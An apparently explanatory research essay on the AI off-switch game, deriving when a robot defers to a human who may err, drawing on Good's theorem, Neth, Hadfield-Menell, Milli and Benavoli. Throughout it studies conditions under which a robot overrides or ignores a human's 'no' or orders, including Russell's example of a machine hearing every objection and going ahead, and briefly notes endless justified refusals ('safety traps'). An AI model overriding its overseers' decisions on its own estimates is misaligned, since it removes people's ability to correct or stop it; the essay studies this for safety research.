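In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that if an agent has even slight doubt that it will update correctly, ignorance will be the better choice in some decision. An agent that always updates correctly may still have this doubt, and Neth thinks it should, since a stroke could damage anyone's reasoning. He also expects machines to have it, because conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, even to approximate, and a capable machine would presumably know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong.

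The theorem can still hold under some departures from exact conditionalization, however. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to observations that make something more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth in bad light. Skyrms reduces the requirement to the agent's trust in its future beliefs. The agent must now consider coffee 70% likely on the supposition that it will end up 70% sure of coffee, and the same must hold for every other belief it might come to have. Ulysses fails this condition because he expects the sirens to convince him that the rocks are safe, but does not now regard his being convinced as evidence that they are.

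A machine that only approximates conditionalization can still value information if it expects its approximations to be well calibrated. A small chance of being badly wrong breaks that condition, and Neth is right that some decision will then depend on that chance. But only a close decision would, and the one in the kitchen example isn't close.

### Choices that are evidence about the world

In Good's setting, the agent learns nothing from its own choice about the facts that determine its payoff. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, removes that assumption. You can take only a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. An experimenter has already predicted your choice, and she put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. Suppose she is right nine times in ten.

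Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you are performing them. It favours taking only the closed box, which has an expected value of $900,000. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside before you choose. Once you have seen the contents, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever they are, so you know you will take both if you look. The predictor is just as accurate about people who look, so looking lowers your expected winnings to $101,000, and under this theory you should refuse the offer.

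Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and Skyrms argues that Good's theorem still holds under it. Neth cites 1990 work by Patrick Maher in which the theorem fails for causal theories too when acts are correlated with facts. Such correlations can arise when someone predicts the act, and software is easier to predict than people because its developers can run a copy first. But Alice's opinion of a hotel doesn't depend on anyone's prediction of what Rob will book, so this failure has little bearing on the basic off-switch game.

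### Evidence that does not form a partition

A robot with imperfect sensors is more likely to violate another of Good's assumptions, that the things it might learn are mutually exclusive. Das's *Externalism and the Value of Information* describes a wall that is crimson with probability 0.1, rusty red with probability 0.8, or cardinal red with probability 0.1. You can tell crimson from cardinal, but you can't tell rusty red from either. Someone will offer you a bet that wins $100 if the wall is rusty red and loses $450 if it isn't. On your present evidence, the bet has an expected value of −$10, so you should decline it.

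If you look and the wall is crimson, you can rule out cardinal but not rusty red. Rusty red now has probability 8/9, so the bet seems worth about $39. You take it and lose $450. The same happens if the wall is cardinal. If it is rusty red, you can rule out nothing, so you decline the bet, which you would have won. Looking therefore costs you $90 on average.

The example assumes that you can't tell exactly what you have ruled out. Otherwise, since you rule out cardinal only when the wall is crimson, you could infer from having ruled it out that the wall is crimson. Ahmed and Salow, who use a similar case about the hand of an unmarked clock, say it isn't obvious whether people can always tell what their evidence is. They think this is enough to stop Good's theorem from being a platitude.

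The economist John Geanakoplos proved that a weaker condition than a partition is enough. The evidence must be true, the agent must know what it has learned, and any two bodies of evidence it might receive must either exclude each other or be nested, with one including the other. A single sensor that sometimes fails without warning can meet this condition, but two that fail independently may not. In another of Das's examples, a wall is red with probability 0.99, but if it is white, a red lamp hides this. The wall is sandalwood with probability 0.99, but if it isn't, perfume hides this. A bet wins $100 if the wall is both red and sandalwood and loses $5,000 otherwise, while declining pays nothing. Someone who inspects the wall before deciding, and counts as evidence whatever her working senses have told her, takes the bet whenever at least one sense is working. On average this loses her $0.99.

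A robot can avoid this problem by updating on the fact that its camera reports red, rather than on the wall's being red, which may be harder for people to do. Every wall in the example looks red and smells of sandalwood, so the robot learns nothing, declines the bet and loses nothing. Logged sensor readings do form a partition, but the robot loses the protection this gives if its designer lets it treat those readings as facts about the world.

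### Other players

Good's agent decides alone. In a game, other players may behave differently because they know an agent has information. Suppose two farmers can both gain security by agreeing to share their storm losses. If the second farmer knows that the first has already read tomorrow's forecast, he may take the first farmer's offer as a sign that a storm is heading for that farmer's field, and refuse. The first farmer is then worse off for having read the forecast, even though it was free.

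This depends on the players wanting different things, but the human and the robot in an off-switch game want the same thing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2025) finds that more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff when they play optimally. It also finds that limited communication can make the robot defer less often, so a higher shared payoff doesn't guarantee more deference.

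### What a robot gives up when it defers

The proof of Good's theorem relied on the agent being able to choose $a^*$ after every result. A robot that defers can't do this. If Alice says no, Rob can't book the hotel.

Ahmed and Salow propose a principle they call Conditionality, which is that a rational agent makes its act depend on the answer to any question whenever it can do so without giving anything up. Rob could follow one of four rules: book whatever Alice says, book only if she says yes, book only if she says no, or never book. Choosing from these rules can't be worse than choosing between booking and not booking, because the four rules include both of those options. This also holds for agents with Buchak's attitude to risk. When Rob defers, however, it loses the choice among the four rules and accepts just one, booking only if Alice says yes.

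If Alice is rational and her answer gets through, this rule is the best of the four whatever the hotel is worth. So a cautious robot, or one with vague probabilities, would also find deferring at least as good as acting or shutting down. A robot that distrusts its own updating would prefer her decision to take effect without its help. Neth notes that aversion to information can prevent deference if Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself what to do. If her decision takes effect automatically, the danger comes from misleading answers.

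His example uses the confident Rob, for whom the hotel's value is uniform from −10 to 90. Alice's signal is now wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever way she really feels. With probability 0.9 she would like the hotel, which is then worth 45 on average, and Rob books it if the signal is right. With probability 0.1 she would dislike it, at an average of −5, and Rob books it if the signal is wrong. Deferring is worth

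$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

Booking without asking is worth 40. Deferring is worse once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Book without asking | Defer | Hear the answer, then choose | Value of booking after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 | −5 |
| 1% | 40 | 40.09 | 40.09 | −0.8 |
| 2% | 40 | 39.68 | 40 | 2.8 |
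| 5% | 40 | 38.45 | 40 | 11.1 |

The fourth column never falls below the second, as Good's theorem requires. At an error rate of 2%, Rob does best to ignore Alice's answer. It was so sure she would like the hotel that a "no" has about a 16% chance of being a mistake, higher than the error rate suggests, and the gain from a booking she would like is far larger than the loss from one she wouldn't. Hearing her answer neither helps nor harms Rob, so any drawback to asking would be a reason not to ask.

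Deferring becomes worse than booking at the same error rate at which Rob would start to overrule a "no", and this is no coincidence. For any signal,

$$E[U] = P(\text{yes})\,E[U\mid \text{yes}] + P(\text{no})\,E[U\mid \text{no}],$$

and deferring keeps only the first term. It beats booking exactly when $E[U\mid\text{no}]$ is negative, which is when Rob would cancel the booking of its own accord after hearing a "no". In other words, Rob gives Alice the power to stop it only if it expects to agree with her whenever she uses it.

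A more confident Rob would tolerate even less error, which is Neth's answer to the objection that a rate of just over 1% is too pessimistic for so simple a question. Rob defers rather than booking outright as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $L/(G+L)$, where $G$ and $L$ are, as before, the contributions of the good and bad outcomes. For the doubtful Rob, whose range ran from −40 to 60, the limit is 8/26, or about 31%. As Rob grows more confident, $L$ shrinks towards zero and so does the limit, so for any error rate above zero, some prior will make Rob go ahead without asking.

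Engineers also can't remove the problem just by removing noise from the channel, because people lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves. Engineers could instead build Rob to assume that Alice never misleads it, but Neth doubts that this is practical, because a machine with such a naive view of people would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

The strongest reply is that Rob is right not to defer. If Alice's "no" is probably a mistake, booking the hotel serves her better, and how far a robot should allow for human error is a separate question. Neth accepts that Rob's reasoning is sound if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down the right utility function could still rely on the robot to defer. Once signals can mislead, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably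 just as hard. Neth borrows an example from Russell, in which a machine plans to stop climate change in a way that would also permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and thinks people sometimes misreport what they want, it could listen to every objection and still go ahead.

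## Does the robot still defer if the human makes mistakes?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. In their view, a responsible car would not offer its passenger a prominent button for turning it off. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. If its driving did go wrong, the toddler couldn't work out why or respond sensibly. Their point concerns the child's reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

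The incentive to defer, Δ, was never negative when the human always decided correctly, and a robot with no doubt had no reason to defer to a human who could make mistakes. In most real cases, the robot is somewhat unsure and the human is sometimes wrong.

### A human who errs less when more is at stake

The 2017 paper models mistakes with a noisily rational human, who errs at random but seldom when the stakes are high. She lets an action worth $u$ proceed with probability

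$$\pi(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u/\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is. As $\beta$ approaches zero, she becomes rational, and as it grows without limit, her chance of approving any action approaches 50%. With $\beta = 1$, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen has a $\beta$ of 5. She stops 12% of the pots of coffee she would have liked and lets through 17% of those she wouldn't. Deferring to her is worth about 4.7, down from 6 when she made no mistakes, but still well above the 2.8 the robot gets by brewing without asking. Brewing without asking becomes the better choice only once $\beta$ passes about 14.8, when she is wrong more than a third of the time whichever drink she wants.

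### Theorem 2

For a bell-curve belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there is an exact expression for Δ. The covariance identity from the lightning example gave the value of deferring as $\mu E[\pi] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U), U)$. The normal density $p$ satisfies $(u-\mu)\,p(u) = -\sigma^2 p'(u)$, so integrating by parts gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U),U) = \int \pi(u)(u-\mu)\,p(u)\,du = \sigma^2\int \pi'(u)\,p(u)\,du = \sigma^2 E[\pi'].$$

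Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, or how quickly her chance of approving an action rises with its value.

Next, subtract the value of the robot's best choice without asking. If $\mu$ is positive, that choice is to act, and subtracting $\mu$ leaves $-\mu(1 - E[\pi])$ beside the covariance. The quantity $1 - E[\pi]$ is the probability that she stops an action the robot would have taken. If $\mu$ is negative, the best choice is to shut down, which leaves $-|\mu|E[\pi]$, and $E[\pi]$ is the probability that she approves an action the robot would have dropped. Let $C$ be the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Both cases then reduce to Theorem 2 of the paper:

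$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

(The paper's proof sketch assigns the two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decision depends on what the action is worth. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

For the noisily rational human, $E[\pi'] = E[\pi(1-\pi)]/\beta$. The product $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the variance of her decision, and it is close to zero if she almost always presses the switch or almost never does. The robot learns little from such a person, because she would have decided the same way about a better or worse action. It also learns nothing from a person who tosses a coin. Her decision has the largest possible variance, but her $\beta$ is so large that the quotient is effectively zero.

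### How much error the robot will tolerate

A human with normal noise makes the numbers easier to work out. She judges the value of the action with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\tau$ and approves it if her estimate is positive, so $\pi(u) = \Phi(u/\tau)$. Writing $s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$, Theorem 2 becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}\,\varphi(\mu/s) - |\mu|\,\Phi(-|\mu|/s).$$

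This is an illustration, since the human in the 2017 paper follows the logistic curve above. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, the results are:

| Her noise $\tau$ | Gain because her decision depends on $U$ | Loss from being overruled | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.159 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.239 | 0.186 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.240 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.327 | −0.166 |

Between $\tau = 0$ and $\tau = 1$, the gain falls by only 0.022 while the loss rises by 0.081. The human's decisions still depend on what the action is worth, but she overrules the robot more often, and many of the extra interventions are mistakes. Δ reaches zero at a $\tau$ of about 0.88. A less confident robot, with $\sigma = 2$, still has an incentive to defer at $\tau = 1$, where Δ is 0.318.

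For the logistic human, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that deferring is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

To see why for positive $\mu$, note that $\Delta = -E[(1-\pi(U))U]$ and rewrite the chance that she stops the action as

$$1-\pi(u) = \frac{e^{-u/2\beta}}{e^{u/2\beta} + e^{-u/2\beta}}.$$

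Multiplying a normal density by the numerator gives a positive constant times another normal density, whose mean is lower by $\sigma^2/2\beta$. The remaining factor in the expectation is $u$ divided by a function that takes the same value at $u$ and $-u$. Its average under the new density has the same sign as the new mean, so Δ changes sign where $\mu = \sigma^2/2\beta$.

With $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the robot therefore defers if $\beta$ is at most 0.5. A logistic error with $\beta = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of about 0.91, close to the limit of 0.88 for normal noise, so it makes little difference here which of the two curves is used. Doubling $\sigma$ raises the limit on $\beta$ fourfold. The car with the toddler is the opposite case, with a small $\sigma$ and a large $\beta$.

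If $\mu$ is zero, the robot expects acting and switching off to be equally good, so it defers to any human who does even slightly better than chance. If $\mu$ is negative and the human is too error-prone, the robot switches itself off. Human error gives the robot a reason to act without the human's approval only when it expects the action to be good ($\mu > 0$).

### Mistakes of any pattern

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, drops the assumptions that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that human mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, neither of which need hold in practice. The human has only two options, so any mistake means choosing the worse one. Someone who is right with probability $p$ therefore behaves exactly like a rational player whose utility function is reversed with probability $1-p$. The robot's payoff is the same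 as hers when her utility function is intact and the negative of hers when it is reversed.

Five statistics then determine the robot's choice: the probability that the action is good, the average value of a good action, the average value of a bad one, and her chance of deciding correctly in each case. To derive the condition, let $G$ and $L$ be, as before, the contributions of the good and bad outcomes to the robot's expectation. Let $e_+$ be the chance that she stops a good action and $e_-$ the chance that she approves a bad one. Deferring is worth

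$$(1-e_+)\,G - e_-\,L.$$

Acting without asking is worth $G - L$, so deferring beats it when

$$e_+\,G < (1-e_-)\,L.$$

For the robot to defer, the good the human would wrongly prevent must be smaller than the harm she would rightly prevent. Deferring must also be better than shutting down, which requires $e_- L < (1-e_+)G$.

If an action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, then $G$ is 8 and $L$ is 4, so acting has an expected value of $G - L = 4$.

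| Mistakes she makes | Deferring at a 10% error rate | Deferring at a 40% error rate | Deferring beats acting if the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, equally often | 6.8 | 3.2 | 1/3 |
| Only stopping good actions | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1/2 |
| Only approving bad actions | 7.6 | 6.4 | 1 |

If the robot expects an action to be beneficial overall, it would otherwise act without asking, so a human who wrongly approves a bad action makes the outcome no worse. Asking is therefore worthwhile even if the human catches only one bad action in a hundred, provided they never stop a good one. If the robot expected the action to be harmful overall, it would otherwise switch itself off, so wrong approvals would make the outcome worse and wrongly stopping a good action would make no difference.

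When both error rates are equal, the limit is $L/(G+L)$, the same formula that gave about 1.2% for Neth's confident hotel booking.

The five statistics are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose the good action is worth either 2 or 18, with equal probability, instead of always 10. She stops every action worth 2 by mistake, approves every action worth 18, and stops every bad one. Her error rate on good actions is 50%, so the formula gives deferring a value of 4, the same as acting. Deferring is actually worth 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, because the only good actions she stops are those worth 2. The formula gives the right answer if $e_+$ is the share of $G$ that she loses by stopping good actions and $e_-$ is the share of $L$ that she lets through. Noisily rational humans make fewer mistakes when more is at stake,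 so deferring to them is worth more than their raw error rates suggest.

### Systematic bias

Random mistakes tend to cancel out if the robot can ask more than once. In the example, a human who errs 40% of the time in both directions is too unreliable to defer to. But if her mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 32% of the time, and following it is worth about 4.2, slightly more than acting. Asking again doesn't correct a fixed bias, because the human gives the same wrong answer each time.

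The direction of a bias matters as well. Suppose the human never misjudges an action's value but approves it only if it is worth more than some threshold $c$, where a rational human would use zero. For a robot with a bell-curve belief and $\mu = \sigma = 1$, Theorem 2 gives the following:

| Threshold $c$ | Her bias | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Lenient | 0.031 |
| 0 | None | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | Cautious | 0.044 |
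| 1 | Very cautious | −0.101 |

Leniency weakens the incentive to defer but never makes it negative, because a lenient person stops only actions that should be stopped. Caution makes the incentive negative once $c$ exceeds about 0.70. This is a drawback of putting cautious people in charge of the switch, since a robot that expects its action to be good has more reason to bypass them than to bypass lenient people.

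A person can also be wrong more often than right. If she errs 90% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring in the example is worth −2.8. Her answers are still very informative, and a robot that did the opposite of what she said could expect 6.8. But a robot that defers carries out her decision, so it can't benefit from this information.

The robot estimates all these error rates itself. If the car mistakes a competent adult for a toddler, it has the same reason to stop her from switching it off, and its calculation won't reveal the error. Even a correct estimate doesn't settle how a robot should treat a fallible person's orders over many rounds, when it can learn from each one.

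### Learning from the person who makes the mistakes

So far, human error has affected only the decision about the switch. If the robot learned what the human wants from her past choices, those choices may also contain errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes both the learning and the decision about the switch in one model. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. Here the human's message is a list of choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these choices to estimate her utility function, then compares a new option with the one she has now. It can implement the new option, do nothing or defer.

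The running example is a risotto in which only the amount of butter varies, from 1 to 9. The human reports which of two amounts she prefers, for example 6.5 over 3.5 or 7 over 5. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that give her utility for each amount of butter, and updates it on her reports. The reports show only the order of her preferences, so many curves with different heights fit them. Each report may be wrong, because she compares the two options with a normally distributed error added to the utility of each.

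The value of deferring then has a closed form. It agrees with the normal-noise calculation above if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the difference in utility between the two options and $\tau^2$ is twice the variance of each error. The results also match those of the 2017 paper, including its result that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn utility function and 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, as the theorem implies. Three robots that represented their uncertainty deferred in some runs, and they made similar decisions although their approximations differed in quality. This second result is more useful to a designer, because exact updating takes a lot of computation and a rough version seems to preserve most of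 the incentive to defer. However, the simulated people made exactly the kind of errors the robots assumed.

The same paper criticises the reversed-utility model because treating an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive. That criticism is fair as psychology, but the reversed player is only a way to track error rates, and the payoffs are the same without it. A stronger objection is that the robot in that model never learns the person's preferences from her actions.

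Penalising a robot for every message gives one that is already certain what the human wants a reason not to defer, even to a rational human, since it would incur the penalty without learning anything. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep the ability to switch a robot off shouldn't penalise it for asking.

A robot can also allow for mistakes when it chooses what to propose, as the same three researchers show in a longer paper from December 2025 (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*). Their "collaborative" rule selects the proposal with the highest expected value, accounting for the human's possible mistakes. Their "corporate" rule selects the proposal she is most likely to accept, so it would choose an option that is almost certainly a little better than what she has over one that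 is probably much better. The researchers suspect that a company paid per message might favour the corporate rule.

### Options she cannot rank

Some apparent mistakes come from the way a question is asked. Someone who has to choose between two risottos that taste almost the same to her will sometimes pick the one she likes slightly less. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can say she can't tell the difference whenever the gap in utility is below some limit. Her answers then contain no random errors. A robot that is certain of her utility has a reason to bypass her only if the gap is below her limit, whereas with random errors it always has one. When she can't tell, deferring has two possible payoffs, one for each option, less a small penalty for imprecision. The result for an uncertain robot then depends on whether it judges deferring by the lower or the higher expected payoff.

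Sharper senses don't help if she has two aims that conflict. Suppose a new option is 6 better than the present one on her first aim and 4 worse on her second. She may have no settled way of trading one against the other. In the December paper's model, she weighs the aims afresh each time she is forced to choose, and the weights vary around an average. If the average weight on each aim is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the new option has an average advantage of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, so she picks it about 84% of the time. If it were 1 better on both aims, she would pick it every time.

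A robot watching her reversals would take her for an error-prone human, even though she knows exactly how well each option meets each aim. If the robot were also certain of her utility, it would have a reason to bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who compare language models' answers to produce training data usually have to pick one. They regard this as a basic flaw in current methods.

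One paper's remedy is to let the human say that she can't rank the options. Each payoff becomes a list with one number for each aim, and she lets an action go ahead only if it is better on all of them. The paper states that deferring to a rational human is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative beats it on every aim. This is weaker than saying that deferring is best. When the robot knows that an option is 6 better on one aim and 4 worse on the other, neither acting nor deferring dominates, so the paper needs an extra rule that an undecided robot takes no action.

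Even the weaker statement seems to need further conditions. Suppose the robot's beliefs about an action's value on two aims are independent normal distributions, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that the present option is worth 0 on both. Acting is then worth 1 on each aim. Deferring would be worth 1.083 if only one aim mattered, but the human stops the action unless it is good on both. The chance that the other aim also favours the action is 0.841, so deferring is worth 1.083 × 0.841, or about 0.91, on each aim. If the robot compares expected payoffs, as it does elsewhere in the paper, acting is better than deferring on both aims. The human has made no error of judgement, but her refusal of every trade-off affects the robot's choice in the same way as excessive caution would.

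## What does obedience cost in performance?

A robot could treat what the human says as evidence of what she wants and then choose for itself instead of deferring. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out what a person gains or loses when her robot does this. Their robot has to learn what she wants from her orders, some of which are mistakes, whereas Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper took the robot's uncertainty as given.

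### Orders and the autonomy advantage

In each round, the human orders one action from a set. The robot hears the order and can then take any action. Every action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, such as the strength, temperature and price of a cup of coffee. Only the human knows $\theta$, the weights she gives these features. Both players receive the weighted sum $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$ as their reward. A rational human always orders the best action. A noisily rational human orders $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\phi(a)/\beta}$. With two actions, this gives the same curve as in the off-switch game.

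For most of the paper, Milli and colleagues also assume that what the robot does in one round has no effect on the next, so it never has to give up reward now to learn something for later.

A robot's obedience $O_n$ is the probability that it follows the order in round $n$. Its autonomy advantage $A_n$ is the extra reward it can expect compared with following the order:

$$A_n = E[\text{reward of the robot's action} - \text{reward of the ordered action}].$$

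The paper's symbol for this advantage is Δ, but it is a different quantity from the incentive to defer. A blindly obedient robot follows every order, so its advantage is always zero, and only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive advantage.

Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants the same drink every morning, and the robot starts with no idea whether it is coffee or tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. She orders half asleep and asks for the right one 80% of the time. A robot that always makes what she orders gives her an average value of 8 a morning. A robot that learns from her orders makes whichever drink she has ordered more often, and follows the latest order if there is a tie. The table compares her with someone who orders correctly 60% of the time.

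| Morning | Obedience (right 80% of the time) | Advantage | Obedience (right 60% of the time) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.96 | 76% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 81% | 1.42 | 70% | 0.83 |
| 17 | 80% | 1.97 | 63% | 2.01 |
| Limit | 80% | 2 | 60% | 4 |

### What the best possible robot does

In Theorem 1 of the paper, the optimal robot averages the reward weights over its posterior and takes the best action for that average. This maximizes expected reward because the reward is a weighted sum. As in Good's theorem, the optimal robot can't do worse on average than a blindly obedient one in any round, because it could always follow the order. Averaging over the possible rewards removed the incentive to defer in the off-switch game, but it does no harm here because the robot averages after hearing the order.

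The guarantee holds only on average. On the third morning in the example, the robot has a 3.2% chance of ignoring a correct order after two wrong ones and a 12.8% chance of ignoring a wrong order after two correct ones, so ignoring orders helps more often than it hurts.

According to Theorem 2, if the robot's estimate of $\theta$ converges to the true value, the robot's advantage approaches its maximum, which is the reward the human loses through her own mistakes. Its obedience approaches the probability that her order is the best one. In the kitchen, the robot eventually makes the right drink every morning, which means ignoring the woman's order on the 20% of mornings when she asks for the wrong one. A less reliable person loses more reward through her mistakes, so the robot can recover more.

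According to Theorem 3, the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she never makes mistakes and the robot knows this, her latest order is the best action under every $\theta$ the robot still considers possible, and also under their average. Conversely, a robot that keeps learning about an error-prone human will eventually recognise some of her mistakes. This half of the proof assumes that the robot's prior doesn't rule out the truth and that the way she makes mistakes doesn't change.

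### The benefit of the doubt

In a complicated setting, averaging over every possible $\theta$ takes a lot of computation. Maximum likelihood takes less. It ignores the prior and picks the weights under which the human's orders were most probable. By Theorem 2, a robot that uses this method still reaches the full advantage eventually, provided its estimate converges to the true weights. Milli and colleagues were more interested in how such a robot behaves at the start, when it knows very little.

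Any robot that acts on a single estimate of $\theta$ can follow an order only if some possible $\theta$ makes the ordered action best. The paper calls such an order undominated. Suppose the robot can make weak, medium or strong coffee, and the only feature it considers is strength, with values −1, 0 and 1. A positive weight on strength makes strong coffee best, and a negative weight makes weak coffee best. No weight makes medium coffee better than both, so the robot will not make it however often the human orders it.

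Theorem 4 states that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the human's first order whenever it is undominated. It therefore follows the first order whenever any other robot of this kind would. To see why, take a $\theta$ for which the order is best and multiply all its weights by a large number. The gaps between actions grow, so a noisily rational human becomes almost certain to give that order. Once its probability exceeds one half, it is more probable than all the other orders together, and under this model the most probable order is also the best action. The maximum-likelihood estimate makes the order at least that probable, so the robot obeys. (The probability keeps rising as the weights grow and never reaches 1, so there is no maximum unless the designer caps their size.)

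The optimal robot gives no such guarantee. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that the woman wants coffee, and she orders tea. With her 20% error rate, the chance that she wants coffee is still about 69%, so the robot makes coffee. A maximum-likelihood robot makes tea. On average, the maximum-likelihood robot earns 8 that morning and the optimal robot earns 9. A designer who doesn't trust the 90% has good reason to accept the loss of 1 in exchange for obedience.

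### The simulations

Milli and colleagues tested a maximum-likelihood robot in a simulation with 10 actions and 10 features. They drew the human's weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each run and drew new features for every action from the same distribution in each round. They set the human's $\beta$ to 2. The robot earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its advantage rose towards the maximum. As it learned, it became less obedient, until it followed only orders to take the best action.

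They also compared humans with $\beta$ set to 1, 2, 5 and 10. The robot eventually gained a larger advantage with noisier humans, but it took longer to do so because each order carried less information. The kitchen example shows the same pattern. The advantage with the person who is right 60% of the time is half the advantage with the other person on the third morning, overtakes it on the seventeenth, and ends up twice as large.

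The simulated humans made mistakes in exactly the way the robot assumed. The authors think a real robot's model of people will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and warn that the autonomy advantage "can easily become the rebellion regret". Ryan Carey later based a criticism of these theorems on this weakness. The authors then tested two kinds of error in the robot's model.

### Wrong noise and missing features

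A maximum-likelihood robot chooses the same action even if it is wrong about how error-prone the human is (Theorem 5). The probability of an order depends only on $\theta/\beta$, where $\theta$ is the vector of weights and $\beta$ is how error-prone the human is. A robot that assumes twice the true $\beta$ will therefore estimate weights twice as large, which leaves the best action unchanged.

The optimal robot is more fragile because $\beta$ determines how much weight it gives orders relative to its prior. If the robot begins 90% sure that the woman wants coffee and believes she orders correctly 95% of the time, a single order for tea is enough to make it switch. At 80%, tea orders must outnumber coffee orders by two, and at 60% by six. A robot that underestimates her accuracy will keep making coffee for a tea drinker long after it should have stopped. The maximum-likelihood robot makes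 whatever she has ordered most, and it needs to know only that she is right more often than not. But Theorem 5 requires her to be noisily rational at some fixed $\beta$, and the authors acknowledge that people aren't.

The robot's list of features can also be wrong. In the simulation, Milli and colleagues varied the number of features the robot used from 1 to 20, while the human's preferences depended on 10.

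With too many features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list. Its advantage stayed positive and still reached the maximum, because its model could represent the truth by giving the extra features zero weight. With too few features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, meaning a robot that simply followed orders would have served the human better.

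The coffee example suggests why. The woman likes medium coffee, but a robot that sees only strength has to treat her order as a mistake. If the robot also had the square of the strength as a feature, a negative weight on it would make medium coffee best, and the robot could do what she asked. The same limit applies to ten actions with random features. A robot with one feature can justify only the orders for the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature. With nine or more features, it can justify any of the ten orders by choosing suitable weights. The authors conclude that designers should err on the side of giving the robot a more complex model.

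### Checking for a bad model

A robot can also use Theorem 4 to test its own model. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should follow nearly every first order, as long as dominated orders are rare. If the robot finds it would often refuse a first order, its model is probably missing features.

The robot begins with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each of these orders, it estimates $\theta$ from that order alone and checks whether it would have followed the order based on that estimate. If the fraction it would have followed is below some threshold close to 1, the robot stays obedient permanently. Otherwise it starts acting on its estimates. Neither the trial period nor any other way of mixing in blind obedience reduces the advantage the robot eventually reaches, provided the share of blind obedience shrinks to zero.

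With a trial period of ten orders, this robot outperformed the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and matched it when none were missing.

The check can detect only errors that make orders impossible to justify. In the simulation, a robot with nine of the ten features would pass it every time. The check is useless when the human has just two options and the robot's model places no limits on $\theta$, because whichever she chooses, some weights will justify it. She is in this position in the off-switch game, so a robot could not discover that its model of her values is bad by checking whether it can make sense of her decisions.

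Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience for now, and eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders. Other researchers study the same choice as "intelligent disobedience". *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a machine's freedom to disobey should match the level of autonomy it has been given. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig (2026) models a human who instructs an assistant that has different information, and identifies "safety traps" in which each refusal is justified because it avoids harm, but the assistant never achieves what the human wanted.

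### Making a robot more uncertain on purpose

A designer who worries about overconfidence could build the robot to be less certain of what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this option in the off-switch paper, using the example of a designer programming a robot for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how the value of an action varies among customers, and the robot will get a noisy observation of how much this customer values the action. She can make the robot more uncertain by programming it to treat the observation as noisier than it is.

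Making the robot more uncertain about human objectives than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces. In calculations for the off-switch game, the average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and it fell when the designer added more.

When the robot's belief has a mean and standard deviation of 1 and the human's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, deferring is worth 0.166 less than acting. If the designer doubles the standard deviation of the robot's belief to 2, the robot calculates that deferring is worth 0.168 more than acting. It therefore defers, and the human loses 0.166 on average each time.

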